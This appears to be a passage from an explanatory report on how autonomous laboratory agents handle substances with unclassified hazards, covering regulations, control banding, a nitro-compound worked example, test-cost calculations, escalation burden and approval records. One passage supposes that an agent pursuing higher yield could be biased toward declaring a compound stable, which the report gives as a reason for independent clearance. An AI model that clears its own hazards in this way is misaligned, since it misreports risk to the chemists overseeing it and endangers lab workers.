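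Repeatability is another difficulty. A lookup in a fixed copy of a database gives the same answer every time, but many models can give different answers to the same question, and a provider may replace the model without the laboratory changing anything. Suppose a model gives the right verdict on a step 99% of the time, independently on each occasion. If the agent repeats the step 100 times, the chance that every verdict is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

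A database can return the same error at every lookup. The 240 °C on Clearon's data sheet was such an error, but it was easy to trace. Once someone finds an error like this, they can correct it in one place. When PubChem revised its entry for the powder, every agent that looks it up there gained the new warning. Nobody can correct a single error in a language model with the same confidence, and the next version of the model may bring it back.

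These advantages depend less on whether a value is in a database than on whether it can be traced to a measurement. Hastedt and colleagues obtained GPT-4o's scores before the planner ran, so those scores are as repeatable as any database entry, but many may be based only on what the model inferred from the chemical structure. A laboratory that stores inferred values should record their origin with them. In the planner's list, about 150 scores would carry the name of a published source. The other 1,225 would carry "GPT-4o", the date, the prompt and the model's justification, so that a chemist could check the ones that matter and a safety rule could exclude the rest.

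## What should an agent do when a hazard is unclassified?

An autonomous science agent will eventually plan a step with a substance that nobody has tested or whose hazard records conflict. Chemists have always had this problem, and regulators and safety committees have set default rules for it. These rules are a good starting point for an agent, but they were written for human workers, who can smell a leak and step back from the bench.

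### Default rules for people

Under the US laboratory standard (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), an employer must assume that a by-product of unknown composition is hazardous and apply the laboratory's written safety plan to it. If a substance made for the laboratory's own use has a known composition, the employer must instead determine whether it is hazardous. This wording still appears to be in force, since OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* lists no amendment after March 2012.

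An agent's novel compounds usually have a known composition, because the agent designed them. The employer therefore has to decide whether they are hazardous, but the standard doesn't require a test or specify what to conclude without data. A laboratory may end up treating an unidentified residue more cautiously than a new compound, even if it knows nothing about the toxicity of either.

The assumption also covers only some hazards. The standard defines a hazardous chemical as one that is classified for a health hazard or that can suffocate people by displacing air. This definition leaves out physical hazards, such as explosives and self-reactive substances. The standard sets no limit in grams, but it applies only to work on a "laboratory scale", in containers that one person can handle easily and safely. It exempts uses with no potential for employee exposure, such as self-contained test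 kits. The operator of a closed robotic cell might claim this exemption, but employees could still be exposed when they open the cell to clean or repair it.

The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a widely used American handbook, advises chemists to treat all new compounds, and all substances of unknown toxicity, as toxic. Its reason is that research laboratories handle hundreds of thousands of chemicals, and the specific health hazards of most are generally unknown. It also advises chemists to assume that any mixture is more toxic than its most toxic ingredient. This assumption is much stricter than the GHS formula, under which adding water to a poison lowers the mixture's calculated toxicity. An appendix to the laboratory standard repeats the handbook's advice but creates no legal duties.

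Transport rules also cover substances with unknown hazards, because laboratories send samples away for testing. Under the United Nations model regulations (2019), a sender who is uncertain of a sample's hazard class assigns a tentative one, based on the official criteria and what the sender knows about the sample. The sender must use the most severe packing group available for that type of goods, where the packing group indicates the degree of danger. Each package can hold up to 2.5 kilograms of the sample and no other goods. These rules do not apply to suspected explosives.

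A separate provision covers organic samples with energetic groups, such as nitro groups. If the available data don't allow a more precise classification, these samples may travel as type C self-reactive substances, the same type as AIBN. Known explosives, substances that showed explosive effects in tests, and compounds designed as explosives don't qualify. These provisions come from the 21st edition of the United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods*; the UN has since published a 24th.

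### Control banding

Control banding is a way to choose precautions for a substance that has no official exposure limit. The best-known version, COSHH Essentials from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts a substance in a hazard group according to its hazard statements. The hazard group, the amount used (grams, kilograms or tonnes) and how easily the substance gets into the air as dust or vapour together determine which of four levels of control applies: general ventilation, extraction at the source, containment, or advice from a specialist.

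This method works with limited data, but it needs at least a hazard statement. In the original scheme, dusts and vapours that fit no other group go into the mildest one. This default is reasonable for an assessed substance, but it could put an untested poison in the same group as a mild irritant.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a version for nanomaterials that handles missing data better. It scores factors such as particle shape and solubility, and gives each unknown factor 75% of the maximum points. The result is containment if every factor is unknown, or specialist advice if one is known to be severe and the rest are unknown. Each new measurement can lower the level of control, which gives laboratories a reason to make it.

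| Rule | Assumption about an unknown | Quantity | Hazards covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US laboratory standard | by-products of unknown composition are hazardous | containers one person can handle | health |
| *Prudent Practices* | new compounds are toxic | no fixed limit | toxicity |
| UN rule for samples | tentative class, at its most severe level | 2.5 kg per package | most, but suspected explosives can't travel |
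| UN rule for energetic groups | type C self-reactive | limits in a separate packing instruction | decomposition |
| Control banding | varies by version | grams to tonnes | inhalation and skin contact |

Of these rules, only the exclusion of suspected explosives requires people to stop work. A chemist who treats a new compound as toxic wears gloves, uses a fume hood, avoids smelling it and continues working. A programmer who implements "treat as toxic" as "block" or "escalate" makes the rule much stricter than the handbook's. A robot in a ventilated enclosure already has many of these precautions in place, so unknown toxicity alone is often a poor reason to interrupt it.

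Assuming the worst is also ambiguous when the possible hazards call for opposite precautions. Sealing a vessel keeps a toxic vapour in, but it can make the vessel burst if the contents decompose and give off gas. The agent then needs equipment that handles both hazards, such as a vent leading to a scrubber, or an amount of the substance so small that neither hazard matters.

### Four statuses and five responses

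An agent should start by checking the status of each hazard of a substance separately, because a compound may have a cancer classification but no stability data. A hazard can be unclassified because data are missing or because they conflict, and the agent should handle these two cases differently. The five possible responses are to proceed within limits, substitute another substance, reduce the scale, test for the hazard, or escalate.

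| Status of the hazard | Question for the software | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified | Is the plan within the limits a chemist set for this class and category? | proceed within limits | substitute or escalate |
| Below the criteria | Is the plan within the conditions of the test or assessment? | proceed within limits | treat as "no data" |
| No data | Can the equipment contain the worst plausible outcome at this amount? | proceed within limits | reduce the scale, then test; escalate if neither is enough |
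| Conflicting data | Would the plan be acceptable under the strictest credible record? | proceed within limits | test or escalate |

The software repeats this for every ingredient, every expected product and every pair in the vessel, then follows the most cautious response. The "conflicting data" row saves a lot of unnecessary work, because two records can disagree without affecting the decision. For example, if one supplier puts a liquid in Category 2 for flammability and another in Category 3, a robot that keeps all flammable liquids away from sparks can proceed.

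The National Research Council ranks substitution first among ways to reduce exposure, ahead of fume hoods and other engineering controls. But a program that only counts hazard statements will rank an untested solvent, which has none, above a well-studied one that irritates the eyes. A replacement should therefore fall below the criteria for the hazard in question. The National Research Council also warns that slight changes to a procedure, including a new solvent, may have unintended consequences, so the agent has to run the whole procedure again after a substitution.

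Reducing the scale is often the easiest response for a robot that works in microlitres. According to the University at Buffalo's *Toxic Materials Handling in the Laboratory*, a laboratory may need only some of the special precautions for highly hazardous chemicals if the total amount is a small fraction of the harmful dose. Nobody knows the harmful dose of an untested compound, but the GHS stand-in value for the most toxic category, 0.5 mg/kg, gives a pessimistic estimate of 30 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. The 0.2 milligrams in a well of the Toronto plate is less than 1% of that, while a 10-milligram vial holds a third of it. The estimate applies only to swallowing, and a few poisons are harmful at even lower doses.

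There is less guidance on how much of a possible explosive is too little to matter. A US ammunition makers' association asked the transport regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), to exempt minute amounts of explosives below a set threshold. In *Hazardous Materials* (2026), PHMSA declined to consider the request because it was not part of the agency's original proposal. A laboratory therefore has to base its own threshold on what its enclosure can withstand.

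The obvious test for stability is calorimetry on a few milligrams of the substance. The dangerous goods regulations now include a calorimetric screening method for self-reactive substances (BAM, 2025), so a small test can support an official classification as well as a laboratory's own decision.

### A novel compound with a nitro group

Suppose an agent proposes a novel compound with one nitro group and a molecular weight of 350. It plans to make 5 grams in 50 millilitres of toluene at 80 °C. The reagents are all classified, and the plan is within the laboratory's limits for them.

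1. The software searches for the compound and finds nothing, so its stability and toxicity both have the status "no data".
2. It finds the nitro group in the structure. A nitro group releases roughly 350 kilojoules per mole when it decomposes, so the estimate for this compound is 1,000 joules per gram.
3. It calculates the worst plausible outcome. Five grams could release 5,000 joules, enough to warm the mixture by about 50 °C if no heat escaped. The mixture would reach 130 °C, and toluene boils at 111 °C. The vessel isn't built for that, so the plan fails.
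4. The agent reduces the plan to 50 milligrams in 5 millilitres. The same calculation now gives a rise of about 6 °C, and the plan passes.
5. The robot makes the compound in a ventilated enclosure and puts the waste in a separate bottle, because nobody knows what the by-products react with.
6. The laboratory tests 3 milligrams by calorimetry.

Step 4 works only because the agent dilutes the mixture as well as scaling it down. Half a gram in 5 millilitres would have the same concentration as the original plan and could still warm by 50 °C, although a small vessel loses heat faster and holds less that could spill.

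If the calorimeter shows 700 joules per gram and no heat release below 260 °C, the energy is under AstraZeneca's limit of 800 joules per gram for routine processing. Subtracting a margin of 100 °C for larger amounts gives a limit of 160 °C, so the agent can make the 5 grams at 80 °C. The same margin failed at Optima Belle, where the company applied it to a supplier's figure that didn't fit the conditions in the dryer, but here the laboratory knows how it made the measurement. For 5 kilograms, the margin would still be a poor substitute for further tests.

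If heat release starts at 150 °C instead, the limit is 50 °C and the plan fails. The agent then escalates to a chemist, who can use the measured energy and starting temperature. A laboratory without a calorimeter could send a sample elsewhere for testing under the United Nations rule for energetic groups, such as nitro groups.

The compound's toxicity remains unclassified. The agent can still make the compound in the enclosure, but a robot should not carry an open vial of it through a room where people work.

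### When is a test worth its cost?

Suppose harm would cost 1,000 units, a test costs 5 and detects 95% of hazards, and p is the probability that the step would cause harm. Proceeding without a test has an expected cost of 1,000p. Testing first costs 5 plus the harm from the hazards it misses, which is 5 + 50p if the agent avoids every hazard it detects. The two are equal when

p = 5 / (1,000 × 0.95) ≈ 0.53%

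Testing is therefore better than proceeding when the chance of harm exceeds about one in 190. The table also includes escalation, assuming that a chemist's review costs 20 units and misses 1% of hazards.

| Probability of harm | Proceed | Test first | Escalate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 5.5 | 20.1 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 7.5 | 20.5 |
| 50% | 500.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

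With these numbers, testing has the lowest expected loss at probabilities from about 0.5% to 37.5%, and escalation has the lowest above that. False alarms make testing less attractive. If the test wrongly flags 10% of harmless compounds, and abandoning a step loses 20 units whether or not the alarm was right, the break-even probability for testing rises from 0.53% to 0.75%.

A less sensitive test barely changes the break-even probability but leaves much more expected harm. AstraZeneca found that its pressure test had a sensitivity of about 70% when compared with the official detonation tests. At 70%, the break-even probability is 0.71%, but for a compound with a 5% chance of causing harm, the expected harm remaining after testing rises from 2.5 units to 15.

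Scale matters far more, because it changes the cost of the harm itself.

| Cost of harm | Example | Probability above which testing pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | a ruined plate of tiny reactions | never |
| 100 | a broken instrument | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | a serious fire in the enclosure | 0.53% |
| 100,000 | an explosion that injures people | 0.005% |

An agent could therefore skip the test for a 0.2-millilitre well but still need one before making 100 grams of the same compound. Calorimetry needs a few milligrams of the compound itself, so the agent has to make the first batch untested, at a scale where the worst outcome is tolerable.

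The least certain number in the calculation is p. If a laboratory has heated 100 similar compounds without an incident, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, almost six times the break-even point of 0.53%. Showing that the rate is below that point would take about 570 compounds in a row without an incident. Even then, the next compound might differ from the earlier ones, especially if the agent chose it for being different.

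Uncertainty about p usually favours testing. Suppose a chemist is 90% sure that a compound belongs to a stable family with a 0.1% chance of harm, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it belongs to an unstable family with a 5% chance of harm. The average chance of harm is 0.59%, most of which comes from the unstable family. That is just enough to justify a test, even though the chemist thinks the compound is probably fine.

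One objection to using a single cost figure is that it puts a price on injuries, which people may adjust until they get the answer they want. A laboratory could address this by setting limits that no calculation can override, such as requiring approval before the agent heats more than one gram of an untested compound. Within those limits, the calculation is a reasonable way to decide which compounds to test first.

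### Fifty escalations a day

If an agent carries out 1,000 steps a day and 5% of them involve an unclassified hazard, escalating every one sends 50 requests a day to a chemist. At ten minutes each, one chemist would need more than eight hours to answer them, which is a full working day. If the steps are spread evenly over 24 hours, about 33 of the requests arrive outside an eight-hour shift.

If each step of a 20-step experiment has an independent 5% chance of needing approval, 64% of such experiments will stop at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice, the unclassified steps will cluster because one untested compound appears in several steps of the same experiment. If the 50 requests concern ten compounds, a chemist can review those compounds instead of all 50 steps.

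Stopping can also be dangerous. At Optima Belle, the powder kept heating itself after the workers stopped the dryer. An agent should therefore check every step before it begins the experiment, when waiting is harmless. For problems that appear later, each step needs a safe stopping state, such as cooling the vessel while still stirring it, and the robot must be able to reach that state without waiting for a reply.

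Frequent requests also make approval less reliable. If 1% of escalated steps are dangerous, a chemist who gets 50 requests a day will see one dangerous step every two days, and could approve everything and be right 99% of the time. Suppose the chemist spots 95% of dangerous steps when reading carefully, but comes to read only one request in five and approves the rest. The chemist then catches only 19% of dangerous steps, while the approval log looks the same.

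A laboratory can test whether its chemist is reviewing the agent's requests carefully by occasionally inserting a made-up request with an obvious hazard. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If the chemist approves the made-up request, the laboratory is sending too many requests or including too little information to judge them.

### Should every unknown count as hazardous?

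There is a good case for treating every unclassified substance as hazardous. The rule is simple, its errors are on the side of caution, and it doesn't require estimating the probability that a substance is hazardous, which nobody can do well. It is also consistent with *Prudent Practices*. After an accident, it would be hard to defend software that treated an untested compound as safe.

The burden of a "hazardous" label depends on what the label triggers. If it triggers an approval step, research can stall. Ten minutes of review for each of the 10,080 reactions in OpenAI's project would have taken 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks for one chemist. Most of that time would have been spent reviewing reactions in wells too small to hurt anyone.

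A strict rule can also lead the agent to make worse choices. If it has to wait for approval to use an untested solvent but can use a classified one immediately, it will tend to choose substances with long records, such as dichloromethane, a suspected carcinogen. It would then be replacing a possible hazard with a documented one to avoid the wait. It would also avoid unfamiliar chemistry, which is much of what a laboratory wants such an agent to explore.

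These drawbacks mostly disappear if the agent takes precautions with unknown hazards by default and needs approval only above a certain scale. It then assumes that every untested compound is toxic, keeps it in the enclosure and stores its waste separately, none of which takes a chemist's time. It asks for approval when the enclosure couldn't contain the worst plausible outcome. The threshold scale depends on a realistic estimate of that outcome, so it needs to be much lower for a compound with an energetic group than for one without.

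### Proposals for autonomous laboratories

The 2026 framework *Safe-SDL* similarly uses conservative assumptions for novel reactions until someone has measured them. This is a sound general principle, but a programmer who adopts the framework still needs something like the "no data" row above for pairs with no compatibility record.

A language model that reviews synthesis plans, as in *ChemTriage*, does so at the right time, before the agent has created a mixture that would be dangerous to leave standing. The model could also collect the relevant records for each request escalated to a chemist, which might cut the chemist's time per request from ten minutes to three. Fifty requests would then take two and a half hours.

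The University of Toronto's system shows how a laboratory can approve a whole campaign at once. A synthesis laboratory could similarly cover hundreds of untested compounds with one approval, such as "any compound with this core structure and no energetic groups, up to 50 milligrams, below 60 °C". But the Toronto limits applied to measurements, not synthesis, so the experiment doesn't show that campaign approval works for untested compounds.

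### Who may clear an unknown?

The US laboratory standard leaves this mostly to the employer. Each laboratory's safety plan must specify which operations need prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates. The plan must also name the people responsible for carrying it out, including a chemical hygiene officer qualified by training or experience. An earlier edition of *Prudent Practices*, from the National Academies Press, lists scaled-up experiments among work that almost always needs some approval.

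The University of Kentucky's *Laboratory Specific Chemical Hygiene Plan for Research Laboratories* is a form that puts this into practice. For each task or material that needs approval, the laboratory enters the requester's role, the approving official's name, and the date. A laboratory can also tick a box to declare that none of its work needs prior approval. Another box requires the head of the laboratory to approve unattended experiments that involve heat or a possible runaway reaction. This requirement would apply to much of the work of an agent that runs overnight.

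US transport law requires someone other than the producer to classify a new explosive. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the producer may send a sample for examination only after the testing agency has assigned it a tentative class in writing. Laboratories could adopt the same separation for severe hazards. An agent whose goal is a higher yield, or a chemist whose project is late, has a reason to conclude that a compound is stable, so someone outside the project should clear it.

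Software can clear routine cases if people have already settled the criteria. Under the 2026 rule, PHMSA lets manufacturers certify certain low-hazard fireworks themselves through an online system that automatically compares their technical data with the standard. The agency relied on 30 years of experience with these products and excluded devices that combine several fireworks. It still checks the quality of the submissions. One standards organization commented that some imported fireworks differ materially from what their makers had submitted. An automatic check of the submitted data can't detect this, just as an agent's software can't detect that a vial's contents don't match its label.

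An agent could therefore be allowed to add a warning, lower a limit or change "below the criteria" to "unclassified" in its own records without approval. Changes in the other direction, such as removing a warning or raising a limit, would have to be made by a qualified person or by software that applies approved criteria to a test result.

### Recording the decision and the result

An approval that says only "compound X is fine" will sooner or later be applied to the wrong experiment. The record should include at least:

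- the structure, physical form and purity of the substance;
- the hazard in question and its status when the agent checked, with the version of each database;
- the approved maximum amount, concentration, temperature and duration;
- the type of vessel and the solvent;
- the evidence, the name of the person who approved the step, and the date when the approval expires.

With these details, software can tell when an approval no longer applies. The National Research Council lists slight changes that can matter, including a new solvent or supplier and a different concentration, scale or construction material. If any of these changes, the agent should restart the procedure. Changes to the approval itself should also have to go through the approval procedure, since the researcher in Toronto was able to raise a campaign's limit outside it.

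The laboratory should store each test result as a measurement with its conditions, such as "no heat release below 260 °C, 3 milligrams, sealed crucible", and derive the status from that record. If it stored only "stable", it could not reassess the status from the record after changing its safety margin.

An uneventful experiment is weaker evidence of safety than a hazard test. If the agent heats 50 milligrams of a compound to 80 °C for three hours and nothing happens, the database should record only those conditions and that outcome. The result supports repeating the experiment under the same conditions, but it doesn't show that the compound falls below the criteria for self-reactivity. Otherwise, a few lucky runs could lead the agent to remove a real hazard from its records.

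Results that contradict a prediction deserve the most attention. St. Olaf College requires its laboratories to review their safety practices when a test result differs from the predicted one. An agent's review should extend beyond the compound tested. If the nitro compound had released 1,600 joules per gram instead of the predicted 1,000, the agent would need to find every other compound that relied on the same estimate and suspend approval of those compounds until someone had recalculated the limits.

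Test results also improve the estimate of p used in the cost calculation. If a laboratory tests 200 compounds from one family and finds four that are dangerous under its usual conditions, it estimates p for that family at 2%, and testing remains worthwhile for steps where harm would cost 1,000 units. If it finds none, the upper limit on p falls to about 1.5%, which is still too high to stop testing. Laboratories that pooled their results could get below the break-even point much sooner, provided they also shared the tests in which nothing happened. The company with 60,000 private reactivity results may already have enough data to do this alone for some families.
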